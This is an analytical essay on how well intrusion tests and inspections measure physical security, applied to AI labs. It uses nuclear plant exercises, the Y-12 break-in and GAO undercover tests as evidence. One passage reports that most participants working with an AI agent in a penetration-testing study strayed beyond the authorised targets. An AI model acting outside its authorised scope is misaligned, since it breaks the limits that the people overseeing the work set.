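The most elaborate tests take place at nuclear plants. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses commercial plants, has run force-on-force inspections at them since 1991, according to its *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. In these inspections, a mock attacking force takes on the plant's own guards. The NRC measures the defence against a "design basis threat", which describes the adversary that plant owners must be able to defend against. Anthropic's definition of "most attackers" serves a similar purpose, but Anthropic wrote that definition itself.

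NRC inspectors spend two weeks on site. In the first week they tour the plant, assess its written defence strategy, run tabletop drills and, at the end, give the attack scenarios to the mock attackers. According to an NRC fact sheet, each inspection includes several commando-style attacks, and the NRC inspects every site at least once every three years. While piloting an expanded programme, the NRC tried out laser equipment, originally developed for the armed forces, that simulates bullets and helps inspectors judge hits and misses.

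A nuclear plant knows the date of a force-on-force exercise in advance, partly for safety and partly so that it can arrange two sets of guards, one to take part and one to protect the real site (NRC, 2013). The exercise therefore measures how well a prepared force fights. It shows much less about whether an unprepared force would notice an attack in time to fight. In *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*, the NRC calls these exercises the most realistic evaluation of the guards' proficiency "short of an actual terrorist attack". That seems fair as a description of how they test fighting, but less so of how they test guards' ability to notice an attack during a routine shift.

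The nuclear industry contracts the mock attackers, who work to NRC specifications but might go easy on the companies that pay them. As a check, the NRC has active-duty US special operations troops help write the scenarios and independently evaluate how well the mock attackers perform. An AI lab that hires its own testers has the same conflict of interest, and could use an independent evaluator to check that the testers really tried.

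### Detection, delay and response

Nuclear security engineers also have a standard way to turn these observations into a number. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977), written at Sandia, presents a method simple enough to run on a hand-held programmable calculator. Mary Lynn Garcia, a former Sandia security engineer, wrote a textbook on the wider approach, *Design and Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems*, the latest edition of which is Garcia (2007). *Nuclear Power Plant Security Assessment Technical Manual* (Whitehead, Potter and O'Connor, 2007) summarises her approach for companies designing new power plants.

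In this approach, a site has to detect an intruder, delay the intruder with barriers, and send people to respond, and each of these depends on the others. A strong door gives the guards no extra time if the intruder gets through it before anyone notices, so Whitehead and colleagues give no credit for delay before detection. An alarm that sounds when the intruder is almost finished is also of little use.

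Sandia's instructors count an alarm as a detection only once a person has judged it to be genuine, so they multiply three probabilities: that the sensor reacts, that the signal arrives, and that somebody interprets it correctly. Suppose a door sensor reacts to 95 per cent of intrusions and its signal always gets through, but the guard, after a month of false alarms from that door, believes only 60 per cent of the real ones. The probability of detection is then 0.95 × 1 × 0.60 = 0.57, although the manufacturer could truthfully advertise 0.95.

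An adversary path is the sequence of barriers that an intruder must pass to reach the asset. At any point on it, a detection is timely only if the delay still ahead of the intruder exceeds the guards' response time. Engineers call the last such point the critical detection point. The probability of interruption is the chance that the site detects the intruder at or before that point, so that enough guards arrive before the intruder has finished. The probability of neutralisation is the chance that the guards, once they have arrived, actually stop the intruder. Multiplying the two gives the effectiveness of the protection on that path:

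effectiveness = probability of interruption × probability of neutralisation

The formula does not include deterrence. *Here's How Real Security Systems Should Be Designed* (Purvis, 2013) reports Garcia's view that deterrence has little value in securing an asset. Whitehead and colleagues consider it extremely difficult or impossible to measure, and warn against assuming that a site has deterred attackers because nobody has attacked it. The same warning applies to a lab that cites its record of no break-ins.

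### A worked example

Suppose an intruder must pass three barriers to get from the street to a room that holds something worth stealing. The barriers take 1, 2 and 4 minutes to pass, in that order. Each has a sensor that can detect the intruder only as they start on that barrier, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Guards arrive 5 minutes after an alarm.

The intruder faces 7 minutes of delay when starting on the first barrier, 6 at the second and 4 at the third. The guards need 5 minutes to arrive, so they come in time if an alarm sounds at either of the first two barriers, but a minute too late if the first alarm sounds at the third. They arrive too late only if the first two sensors both fail, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The probability of interruption is therefore 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

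The third sensor is the best of the three and adds nothing. If the lab replaced it with a perfect one, the answer would still be 0.8. The response time, on the other hand, matters a great deal:

| Guards' response time | Sensors that react in time | Probability of interruption |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 minutes | All three | 0.98 |
| 5 minutes | First and second | 0.8 |
| 6.5 minutes | First only | 0.5 |
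| 7.5 minutes | None | 0 |

The share of attempts interrupted changes in jumps. Guards who take 5 minutes 50 seconds to respond would interrupt 80 per cent of attempts, and guards who take 20 seconds longer would interrupt half. The effect of added delay also depends on where the lab puts it. With guards who respond in five minutes, two extra minutes on the last barrier would give them enough time to act on the third sensor's alarm, raising the share to 98 per cent. The same two minutes on the first barrier would change nothing, because the alarm there already came in time and the guards would have no more time to respond to the later alarms.

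The probability of interruption also depends on when each sensor reacts. Sandia's instructors use a similar example but count each detection at the end of the delay, when the barrier gives way. On that assumption, only the first sensor in our example would react in time, and the probability of interruption would fall from 0.8 to 0.5.

In Sandia's example, an intruder passes a fence, two doors and a wall to sabotage a pump, and guards who need 120 seconds to respond have a 0.64 chance of interrupting the intruder. The instructors then cut the response time to 40 seconds, improve the sensor on the outer door and make the pump harder to sabotage, which raises the chance above 0.99. By their numbers, the faster response alone would have raised it to about 0.89.

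All of these calculations assume that the sensors fail independently. If a single power cut could disable the first two sensors together, the true figure would be lower than 0.8.

Neutralisation is harder to estimate. If the guards in our example stop nine out of ten intruders they reach, effectiveness is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, but the nine out of ten is a guess. Whitehead and colleagues know of no accepted standard method for calculating it. Sandia's instructors had students multiply the probability of interruption by a crude computer estimate of neutralisation, but called this shortcut "now-discredited" and explained that practising analysts would simulate the whole attack instead. In an office, the guard usually finds a calm visitor with a plausible explanation, and neutralisation depends on whether the guard checks it, which an unannounced test can measure directly.

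The calculation so far covers one path. Sandia rates a whole site by its weakest path, assuming that an attacker may find it. So if testers show that one path into a building is poorly protected, the whole building can be rated no better. If they find that the path is well protected, they still don't know how well the others are protected.

The end of the path also depends on what the intruder wants. A thief who takes a laptop still has to carry it out, which gives the guards longer to respond. An intruder who plants a device has little left to do once it is in place, so the guards have less time, unless they later realise somebody was there and search the room.

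### Where the response time comes from

In Sandia's course, analysts take the response time from the site's written plans. The instructors say it should be a time the guards can reliably meet, which is normally longer than their average. It has to cover the alarm reaching a desk, someone assessing it, the call to the guards, and the guards getting ready and travelling.

An auditor visiting our invented lab could confirm that all three sensors exist, that each sends a signal when tested, and that the security contract promises guards within five minutes. On those facts, the probability of interruption is 0.8. If the guards actually take six and a half minutes at night, because they have to fetch a key to the upper floors from another building, the probability is 0.5, though everything the auditor wrote down is still true. An auditor could do better by sampling past alarms and checking when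 the guards arrived, if the guards logged their arrival times accurately.

In a test, somebody times how long a guard takes to reach the door after the alarm sounds. This doesn't require an intruder, because the lab's own security manager could set off the alarm on a quiet night and wait, which costs almost nothing. However, each trial gives only one response time, and guards who take six and a half minutes one night may take four on another.

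## How much does one test result prove?

A lab's defenses vary from day to day. Guards may respond faster or slower, a different receptionist may be on shift, or a delivery driver may have propped open the side door. An intrusion test samples one day. If the testers reach a researcher's desk, they have proved that at least one path was open to them that day, even if later attempts fail. If they don't reach it, they have shown only that their own attempt failed. Another path may have been open, or the same path may have been open an hour later.

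Gary McGraw, then chief technology officer of the software firm Cigital, described the same asymmetry for software in *Beyond the Badness-ometer*, an article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's. McGraw calls a penetration test a "badness-ometer", with readings from "Deep Trouble" to "Who Knows". A program that fails a standard set of attacks is in bad shape, but passing them all shows little beyond the fact that the program withstood those attacks.

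McGraw was writing mainly about automated tools that run a fixed list of attacks, and thought better of penetration tests on networks, where engineers know fairly well what the correct settings are. Buildings are a mixed case, because there is a right way to hang a door but no equivalent standard for how a receptionist should act. Human testers, unlike those tools, can also adapt as they go. Nash (2006), in *ddj*, a thread on a secure-programming mailing list, accepted that testers can never try every attack but argued that the coverage of a skilled one is "actually quite good". McGraw (2006) mostly agreed in a reply.

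So a failed attempt is some evidence of security, but it is hard to say how much. People who assess physical security for a living are wary of overstating it. SecurityInfoWatch's *Debunking vulnerability assessment myths* describes a caller who asked assessors to "test and certify" a new security product. They told him they don't do that.

### What a run of failures rules out

SANS's *What's the point of application pen testing* quotes a question from McGraw's book: "How many tests do you do before you give up" and call a system secure enough? Statistics gives a partial answer. Suppose that each attempt on a building has the same chance *p* of success and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the others. The chance that *n* attempts all fail is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is large, a long run of failures would be a strange coincidence. By convention,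 statisticians draw the line at a coincidence of one in twenty, so they set (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*:

95% upper bound on the success rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |

Five failures in a row are therefore compatible with a method of entry that works nearly half the time. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a shortcut for the same problem in surgery. When a surgeon reports that a complication has never happened, the reader can divide three by the number of patients, if there are more than thirty. For 59 patients that gives 5.1 per cent, almost exactly the figure in the table.

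Commercial intrusion tests are much smaller than this. The security company Secureworks says in *Physical Security Testing* that its standard covert test covers one building. The pension fund CTPF also specified one location for physical social engineering in its answers to bidders for a testing contract (CTPF, 2023). Secureworks does not say how many attempts its testers make. If they failed all four of four attempts, the upper bound on their success rate would be 53 per cent.

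A lab could not easily get 59 attempts by hiring testers, either. *Under the Hoodie 2019* (2019), a penetration testing survey by the security company Rapid7, reports that even the busiest testers rarely complete more than about 20 engagements a year. At that rate, a tester who made one attempt per engagement would need about three years to reach 59, and the attempts would be spread across 59 different buildings.

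The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens airline passengers, can test on the necessary scale because it runs the same procedures at about 440 airports. *TSA Covert Testing* (2019), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes one scenario in which TSA's inspectors tried 280 times to carry certain simulated explosive devices through checkpoints at larger airports. The detection rates are classified, but if screeners had caught all 280 devices, the upper bound on the miss rate would have been about 1 per cent. Because the inspectors pick airports at random, they can also apply the results to airports they did not visit. An AI lab has a few buildings, each with its own doors and staff, so it cannot pool results in this way.

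### What one result should do to an opinion

The formula uses only the number of failures. Someone who has read the lab's audit reports and knows roughly how good the testers are can reason from that information too.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 30 of 100 sites that look equally good on paper are weak, meaning that they would not reliably keep out the kind of attacker the lab says it can stop. Suppose also that testers get into 70 per cent of weak sites and 10 per cent of strong ones, since even strong sites' security sometimes fails. The testers would enter 21 weak sites and 7 strong ones, so 21 of those 28 sites (75 per cent) would be weak. They would fail to enter 9 weak sites and 63 strong ones, so 9 of those 72 sites (12.5 per cent) would be weak.

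For a single site, then, an observer who initially sees a 30 per cent chance that the site is weak should raise that estimate to 75 per cent if the testers get in and lower it to 12.5 per cent if they fail. The higher estimate is still below 100 per cent because getting in proves that a path was open, but not that the site is usually so easy to enter.

The failure in this example is useful evidence, and the bound of 95 per cent for a single attempt would have hidden that. The improvement comes entirely from the assumption that these testers get into 70 per cent of weak sites. If we change the testers, the same result means something different:

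| Testers | Get into weak sites | Get into strong sites | Chance the site is weak, if they get in | Chance the site is weak, if they fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 70% | 10% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Skilled | 95% | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Feeble | 5% | 1% | 68% | 29% |
| Exceptional | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |

When the feeble testers fail, the suspicion falls only from 30 per cent to 29, so the lab learns almost nothing. When the skilled testers fail, it falls to 2 per cent. When the exceptional testers succeed, it rises only to 40 per cent, because they get into most strong sites too. If a lab claims to stop criminals and corporate spies, and a team with the abilities of a state intelligence service gets in, the lab can fairly reply that it never claimed to stop such a team.

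The conclusion also depends on the observer's initial suspicion. An observer who begins with a 10 per cent suspicion ends at 44 per cent after the original testers get in, while one who begins at 60 per cent ends at 91. Two honest people can therefore read the same report and still disagree. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that analysts who have seen no events should nevertheless state what they believed beforehand, because supposedly neutral starting points can give conflicting advice. Analysts could use the 95 per cent bound to be cautious, but according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, the pessimism compounds when they combine several such bounds, as they might for the successive doors in a building.

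### Would other testers have got in?

Outsiders can rarely find out how often a testing firm gets into weak sites. Rapid7 notes that clients nearly always hold the findings under strict non-disclosure agreements. Researchers have measured a related success rate on computer networks, where they can give every tester the same target.

In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of 40 people an identical copy of a network and eight hours to attack it. They paired the participants, mainly by penetration testing experience, and randomly chose which member of each pair could use an AI coding agent. Attackers had to get through the network's internet-facing outer zone to reach its inner zones. The researchers checked every reported weakness against evidence of what the participant had done and scored it by severity.

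All 40 participants got a foothold in the outer zone. Of the 20 who worked without AI, only 3 found any weakness in the inner zones. Their median score was 13, but their top score of 158 was the highest in the study. With AI, 13 of 20 reached the inner zones and the median score was 56.5. The same AI, working alone, never got a foothold inside. Fifteen of the AI users strayed outside the authorised targets at least once, compared with 2 of the others.

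An owner who hired one of the unaided participants at random would have had an 85 per cent chance of hearing that the tester had failed to get into the inner network, even though a skilled enough tester could. The owner would have needed to hire ten of them for an 80 per cent chance that at least one would get through. We can apply these rates to the example above by treating this network as a typical weak site and assuming, generously, that nobody ever gets into a strong one. A failure by an unaided tester would then lower the suspicion that the site is weak from 30 per cent to 27, and a failure by an AI-assisted tester would lower it to 13.

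Eight hours is short, and Yu and colleagues recruited publicly rather than hiring established firms, but professionals show a similar pattern. For *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues paid ten professionals $2,000 each to test a university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines, and asked for at least ten hours of work. Each found between 3 and 13 genuine vulnerabilities, and together they found 49 different ones. Most of the testers found the same two, but most of the others were found by only one or two people. Typical engagements last one to two weeks, so the findings might have overlapped more in a longer test. In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (2022), students testing a single application found 185 distinct vulnerabilities, fewer than three per student.

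Lin and colleagues also found that all ten professionals discovered at least one critical vulnerability that gave them control of a system. The professionals agreed that somebody could seriously compromise the network, though they disagreed about which weaknesses it had. A lab can expect something similar from a building test. If the building is easy to enter, most competent testers will say so, though each will probably list different faults. If it is hard but possible to enter, as the inner zones were in the study by Yu and colleagues, the result depends heavily on whom the lab hired. A lab that has already fixed its obvious faults is in this second situation.

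Results may well vary more between testers for buildings than for networks, because a tester's manner matters as much as technique. A tester who looks like a new graduate and one who looks like a retired police officer will get different treatment at a research lab's front desk, and neither can repeat the test as the other.

Testers are even less reliable about why a failure happened. TSA asks its own testers to decide whether each screener who failed lacked knowledge, lacked skill, or didn't attach enough importance to the procedure. When GAO observed outside teams, the testers gave the same cause for most failures and said they chose it by default after ruling out the other two. If a report says that a lab's receptionist let a stranger in, the lab should trust that finding more than the report's explanation for it.

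### Attempts are not independent

The formula for a run of failures assumes that the attempts are independent. In practice, attempts on one site affect each other and may all fail for the same reason. In the university study, six of the ten professionals found a vulnerability in a server with a modern web interface. None found the same vulnerability in an older server, because their browsers refused to load its outdated page and they gave up. An AI agent that did not use a browser got in. The ten failures were not independent, since one obstacle caused them all. Similarly, a team that tries the same story at the same reception desk on three mornings learns little from the second and third attempts.

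Staff also learn from being tested. If a receptionist catches a tester on Monday, colleagues will hear about it and be unusually alert during Tuesday's attempt. TSA's inspectors test several checkpoints at an airport simultaneously and then leave, because they know no reliable way to stop the news from spreading. They also discard results from officers they have already tested with the same item.

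TSA's experience shows how much results can depend on who runs the test. Alongside the inspectors' programme, the agency had local staff test their own airports. In 2015 a contractor repeated the local staff's tests, and screeners performed worse for the contractor. TSA put this down partly to airports' difficulty in keeping their tests secret. It then sent visiting teams to run the same scenarios as the local ones. In each of the three six-month periods that GAO analysed, the visitors recorded lower detection rates at checkpoints, and the gap was larger than TSA allowed. For checked baggage, where the screener does not normally meet the tester, the gap was within the allowed range. At one airport the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener told GAO that staff often recognised the test bag.

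When a lab reports that its own security team tested its reception desk, the first thing to find out is whether the receptionist had met the testers before.

Real attackers, unlike testers, can also choose which site to attack. Suppose a lab has ten sites, each with the 30 per cent chance of weakness from the earlier example, and each independent of the rest. The chance that at least one is weak is 97 per cent. If the original testers then fail to get into one of them, the chance falls to 96 per cent. The lab learns a good deal about the tested site from the failed attempt, but almost nothing about whether a thief who can choose among sites could find a weaker one. The calculation overstates the thief's chances, since only some sites offer a route to the weights, but a lab should at least say how it picked the site it tested.

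Attackers can also keep trying. If an approach works one time in twenty, somebody who can leave after each failure and try twenty times has a 64 per cent chance of getting in. Testers usually have only a few days and must stay within their contract, which limits what they try as well as how often. *LLMs as Hackers* (Happe and Cito, 2023) reports interviews in which professional testers said they would never look for previously unknown software flaws when attacking company networks, because they lack the time. A spy with months to prepare could look for such flaws, and could also study a building's locks and alarms. Roger Johnston, who assessed physical security at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, goes further in his "Infinity Maxim", which says that any security system has unlimited vulnerabilities, most of which nobody will ever discover. In *Physical Security Maxims* (2008), he describes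 the collection as tongue-in-cheek but essentially correct 80 to 90 per cent of the time.

Testers have some advantages over real attackers. They do not risk prison, and the lab may have given them the floor plans, so a successful entry is somewhat less alarming than it looks.

### How long a result lasts

Results from failed intrusions usually go out of date faster than results from successful ones. A successful intrusion reveals a weakness that remains until somebody repairs it, and the lab can record the repair and the testers can check it. After a failed intrusion, security can weaken without anyone deliberately changing it, for example when a guard company loses its best supervisor or a door closer wears out.

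A test result becomes less informative as a site changes. At the site that kept the original testers out, the suspicion of weakness fell to 12.5 per cent. Suppose that over a year one strong site in five becomes weak and nobody repairs the weak ones. The suspicion then rises to 12.5 per cent plus a fifth of the remaining 87.5 per cent, or 30 per cent, which is what it was before the test. The one in five is a guess, and a stable office might change much more slowly, but the calculation gives some sense of why the US Defense Department's checklist calls for a physical test every twelve months.

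A test result should be treated as out of date as soon as certain events occur. When a lab moves to a new building, the barriers the testers tried no longer protect it, though its staff keep their habits. A merger can be worse, because two badge systems run side by side for some months and employees get used to seeing unfamiliar people with unfamiliar badges. The old result may still describe the doors correctly but be useless for predicting who will challenge a stranger.

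Rapid hiring can also make a test result out of date, even if the doors and cameras stay the same. Suppose an intruder passes five employees on the way to a desk, and each has a 30 per cent chance of stopping somebody they don't recognise. The intruder gets past all five 17 per cent of the time. If the lab then trebles in size, so that everyone meets strangers every day, each employee's chance of challenging the intruder might drop to 10 per cent. The intruder would then succeed 59 per cent of the time. Frontier AI companies have grown quickly, so this is probably the most common reason their test results go out of date.

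A test result can also become outdated because attackers improve. In the study by Yu and colleagues, 15 per cent of testers reached the network's inner zones without an AI agent, and 65 per cent reached them on the same network with one. A test of that network a few years earlier, without AI help, would probably have produced a good report, which would now be out of date even if the owner had changed nothing. It is less clear how much AI helps an intruder walk past a guard, but it can certainly speed up the research before the visit. A published result is therefore much more useful if it includes the date and the tools the testers used.

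## What happened when inspected facilities were put to the test?

Weapons plants, federal offices, hospitals and nuclear power stations have a much longer record of inspections and tests than AI labs. At several of them, we can compare the security described in the paperwork with what happened when somebody tried to get in.

### Three protesters at a uranium store

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year and had a longstanding reputation as one of the most secure sites in the country. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three of its fences and defaced the building that holds the highly enriched uranium. No guard saw them until they had cut the third fence.

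The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns the site. A month later, its internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, published an account of the breach, *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). The alarms had worked, and guards knew immediately that several had gone off at the uranium building, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer stationed inside, beside the place where the protesters came through, checked the area with a movable camera, which the rules did not allow for this purpose. The camera showed the protesters breaching the barriers, but the officer didn't notice them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking outside.

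The protesters also beat on the outer wall with a hammer. Officers assumed they were maintenance workers and told inspectors that workers often turned up at night without warning. Site officials said there was a procedure for approving such work, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two accounts.

The first officer to arrive stayed in the patrol vehicle to take a phone call from a supervisor, and noticed the protesters only when they walked up and surrendered. The officer did not draw a weapon, and let them wander and take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived and took control.

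Sandia counts an alarm as a detection only once somebody has judged it correctly. Hardly anybody did so at Y-12 that night, so the detection system as a whole was nearly useless.

Two months earlier, a DOE assessment had indicated that Y-12's systems were highly likely to detect intruders. The inspector general did not dispute this, but noted that the assessment covered only the alarm system. An outsider who read it before July would therefore have learned nothing about the guards.

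### Faults that managers knew about

A fixed camera covering the area where the protesters broke in had been out of service for about six months. Another device had lost one of its features. Nobody could tell the inspectors how long ago, because staff who tested such equipment checked only that it was sending a signal. If that feature had been working, guards would probably have detected the protesters as soon as they entered the security zone.

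The camera stayed broken partly because Y-12 had put its cameras in a lower category that allowed repairs to wait. DOE required its sites to start repairing critical security equipment within 24 hours, and Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, classed its cameras as critical. A senior contractor official said that Y-12 had to repair critical items within five to ten days, then conceded that this was a goal, not a requirement.

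When a device failed, the site relied on a compensatory measure, such as sending an officer to look at whatever had set off the alarm. Federal officials told the inspectors that they had no power to press the contractor for a repair once it had identified the fault and put such a measure in place. One said a compensatory measure could become permanent if the repair seemed too expensive. A senior security official thought false alarms and the overuse of these measures might have made the guards complacent. Nobody told guards at the start of a shift which equipment was broken, and they often found out only when they tried to use it.

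Managers knew about the faults because the contractors and the federal officials both received a daily report of all degraded equipment. But nobody worked out the faults' combined effect on any one part of the site. An auditor using a checklist would probably have found the paperwork in order, with the broken camera listed and a compensatory measure recorded for it.

Y-12 had also cut back on delay and response. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that runs the weapons sites, had dropped plans for an extra barrier around the uranium building before the building was completed in 2008. Some officials blamed the budget, while another thought the building was strong enough without the barrier. After NNSA told the site in December 2011 to plan for less security money, the guard contractor stopped its nightly interior patrols and ran fewer roving patrols.

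One company managed the alarms and cameras, and another, under a separate contract, employed the guards who had to respond to them. A lab divides the job in a similar way when it rents space in a building with the landlord's cameras and a third firm's guards.

Since at least 2010, official reports had described Y-12's physical security as working properly. The contractors assessed themselves, a federal site office wrote quarterly reports from those assessments, and NNSA gave the contractors high marks based on the quarterly reports. All three favourable opinions therefore relied on the contractors' assessments of themselves.

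### The exercise that guards saw in advance

An unannounced test would probably have exposed the slow response at Y-12, since three intruders exposed it by hammering on a wall. But Y-12 had been testing its guards for years, and DOE already had reason to distrust some of the results.

Live exercises at Y-12 cost $50,000 to $85,000 each in the early 2000s, so the site simulated attacks on a computer and staged only some of them. On 26 June 2003 it staged four. The simulations had predicted that the guards would decisively lose two, but they won all four. The site's federal manager became suspicious and asked for an investigation. According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004), two of the guards who took part had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had influenced their actions. The inspectors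 called the results tainted and advised against relying on them.

The manager could spot a suspiciously good result only because someone had written down beforehand how the exercise should go. Labs could easily do the same. If the security team and the testers each record what they expect before an intrusion test, they will question a surprising pass as readily as a surprising failure.

The inspectors then interviewed more than 30 current and former guards and supervisors. Several described similar leaks going back to the mid-1980s, under a succession of contractors. They said that managers had told the guards which building and wall the mock attackers would go for, and whether to expect a diversion. They also described other ways of gaining an advantage:

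- A guard would follow the mock attackers while they toured the site to prepare.
- Managers parked trucks where the defenders would need cover, or replaced less prepared guards with better ones.
- Six or seven extra guards, who would not normally have been available during a shift, waited on stand-by to join in.
- Guards disabled the laser equipment that registers hits, by removing the batteries or covering the sensors with tape, mud or Vaseline.

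The inspectors found no documents to confirm or refute any of this, but considered the testimony compelling. Two employees of Wackenhut, the guard contractor since 2000, denied leaking anything. They said the company trained its guards on the most vulnerable parts of the site, which the exercises also targeted, so a colleague could mistake ordinary training for a tip-off. That explanation is plausible for some of the stories, but not for the one about the batteries.

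Wackenhut also helped plan the exercises its own guards took part in, and it had money at stake. The Vindicator's *Probe finds guards cheated in nuke plant terrorism drills* reports that the company received $2.2 million in award fees and an "outstanding" rating for the period that included the June exercise.

About a month after the 2012 break-in, DOE sent inspectors to examine security at Y-12. One of them noticed a copy of a guard test in the patrol vehicle of the contractor official escorting him. A sample of officers was due to take that test the next day, and the DOE Office of Inspector General reports that officials suspended testing and rewrote it. This was a written test, not a mock attack, but a leak makes the results of either unreliable. Associated Press' *DOE Blamed for Compromised Security Test* adds that the questions had circulated widely among Y-12's officers, and that the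 inspector general thought other sites might have had similar undiscovered leaks.

### Undercover visits to public buildings

GAO, the US Congress's audit office, tests guards with its own undercover investigators. In 2009 it picked ten federal buildings in four cities, all on a list of sites with more than 450 employees and many public visitors. The Federal Protective Service (FPS) was responsible for their security and relied on guards from private companies.

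GAO's *Homeland Security* (2010) reports that investigators carried the parts of a bomb into all ten buildings, after weakening the explosive so that it could not go off. They had planned more tests but stopped after succeeding every time. Two of the buildings, both leased, had no guard at the entrance that day, and the guards at the other eight all failed to stop the investigators. At three buildings the guard was not looking at the X-ray screen when some of the parts went through. At another, a guard asked about an item in a briefcase and then let it pass. The investigators assembled the bomb in a restroom. Where the restrooms were locked, employees let them in when asked. They then walked around several floors with the finished device in a briefcase.

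GAO chose the buildings by judgement rather than at random, so it did not apply the result to other sites. Its report does not name the buildings, and the exact components and how investigators hid them are classified.

However, when GAO reviewed a random sample of 99 FPS performance evaluations of the guard companies, 82 gave a rating of satisfactory or better. All seven companies that GAO had found using guards with expired certificates or training records had received such ratings. In one region, almost 1,500 guards had gone without required training on X-ray machines and metal detectors since 2004, and they were still at work in January 2010.

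After GAO's tests, FPS ran 53 of its own with guns, knives and fake bombs. The guards missed the item in 35. In one of the few tests GAO watched, the walk-through detector and then a hand-held wand both reacted to a hidden knife, but the guard could not find it and the tester got in. Only two of that building's eleven guards had received the required training. In another, the guards stopped a tester with a fake gun, and while they were all watching him, a second tester walked past with two knives.

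GAO tested the same guard force again for its *Federal Protective Service* (2025). Investigators tried 27 times at 14 buildings to bring in a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife, and guards found the item 14 times. In FPS's own records of 488 usable tests from 2020 to 2023, guards also missed the item about half the time. Guards may have improved since 2009, but the comparison is weak because the testers used different items and hid them differently. GAO removed sensitive details from the public version.

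FPS had learned little from its hundreds of tests. It recorded "human factor" as the reason for more than 80 per cent of the cases GAO reviewed, including several where the tester's description pointed to faulty equipment or a poorly done second search. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted 402 to 0 for a bill that would require FPS to collect and analyse covert test results in a standard way and to have companies retrain guards who fail, according to Government Executive (2025), a news outlet that covers US federal agencies.

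For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a multi-tool with an illegally long blade into all 30 Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) medical facilities they visited. Only two had metal detectors, which neither VA policy nor the federal standard requires, so at most sites the test showed that a control was absent, not that staff had neglected one. One of the two detectors was switched off or otherwise out of use. The other sounded, but nobody questioned or searched the investigator.

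At 16 of the facilities, investigators also tried to enter areas closed to the public, which resembles what a tester would do in an AI lab's offices. They got into such areas at eight, including staff offices and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors kept them out at five, and staff stopped and questioned them at two after they had gone in. The investigators tried doors as opportunities arose rather than making a determined effort to get in.

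VA already knew about many of its weaknesses. Its risk assessments from October 2022 to March 2025 had identified 3,609 vulnerabilities at medical facilities, each with a recommended remedy. For more than 80 per cent of the remedies, VA had not recorded whether it would act. GAO later told Congress that its undercover tests had exposed problems related to those in VA's own assessments. A VA spokesman responds in Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren't detecting knives or booze* (2026) that the department has brought its police under a single office and is working to raise their pay.

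Airport screening would make a useful comparison, but TSA's detection rates are classified.

### Armed exercises at nuclear plants

The NRC tests every operating nuclear power plant in the US and publishes a count of the results. In 2025 it ran 33 force-on-force exercises, or mock attacks, in 18 inspections. Seventeen of the inspections were at power plants and one was at a site that processes weapons-usable uranium. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* classes 30 of the exercises as effective, meaning the guards carried out their protective strategy as approved. One was marginal, because the attackers destroyed part of a set of vital equipment before the guards stopped them. Two were ineffective. In 2023, one exercise out of 35 was ineffective.

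There were eight ineffective exercises from 2018 to 2025, ranging from zero to two a year, so the differences between years mean little. The NRC gave all eight its lowest grade of finding, "very low security significance". The NRC requires plants to correct serious weaknesses promptly, but a reader could easily take that grade to mean the attackers had nearly failed. The public version does not describe how the attackers won because the NRC keeps those details in a restricted enclosure.

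These plants do far better than the federal offices, though their guards know the date in advance. The exercises also took years of changes to become as credible as they are. In 2003, GAO criticised earlier ones for using more guards than a plant had on a normal day, attackers without training in terrorist tactics, and rubber guns. The NRC, which had suspended the programme after the September 2001 attacks, relaunched a redesigned version in November 2004.

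For the new version of the tests, the nuclear industry chose Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, according to an NRC special inquiry, or 30 out of 64, according to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a campaign group. At those plants, Wackenhut employed both the attackers and the defenders, so a successful attack would have embarrassed its own guards. According to the NRC, the Department of Energy had proposed supplying an attack force itself.

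In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, Brian complained that plants heard about exercises eight to twelve weeks ahead and that some of the referees who decided who had "died" were plant volunteers with no security experience. GAO reported in 2006 that details of a planned attack had leaked before an exercise it observed and may have helped the guards.

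The programme is now changing again. US law requires the NRC to hold these exercises at least once every three years, to simulate the official threat as far as practicable, and to limit conflicts of interest that could influence the results. In the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), the agency's staff proposed several changes in February:

- The NRC would stop calling exercises effective or ineffective, and a lost exercise would no longer count as a finding in itself.
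- Plants could write the detailed attack scenarios themselves, using targets and lines of attack chosen by the NRC, which would then have to approve the result.
- An industry-designed scoring system would limit how many of the official threat's abilities the attackers could use in one exercise.
- The NRC would no longer test some tactics live, such as going through narrow unattended openings, because it finds them hard to simulate fairly.

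The staff argued that the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes about scenarios, and that plants would learn more from exercises without labels. They also listed drawbacks, including a possible perception that plants were designing their own tests.

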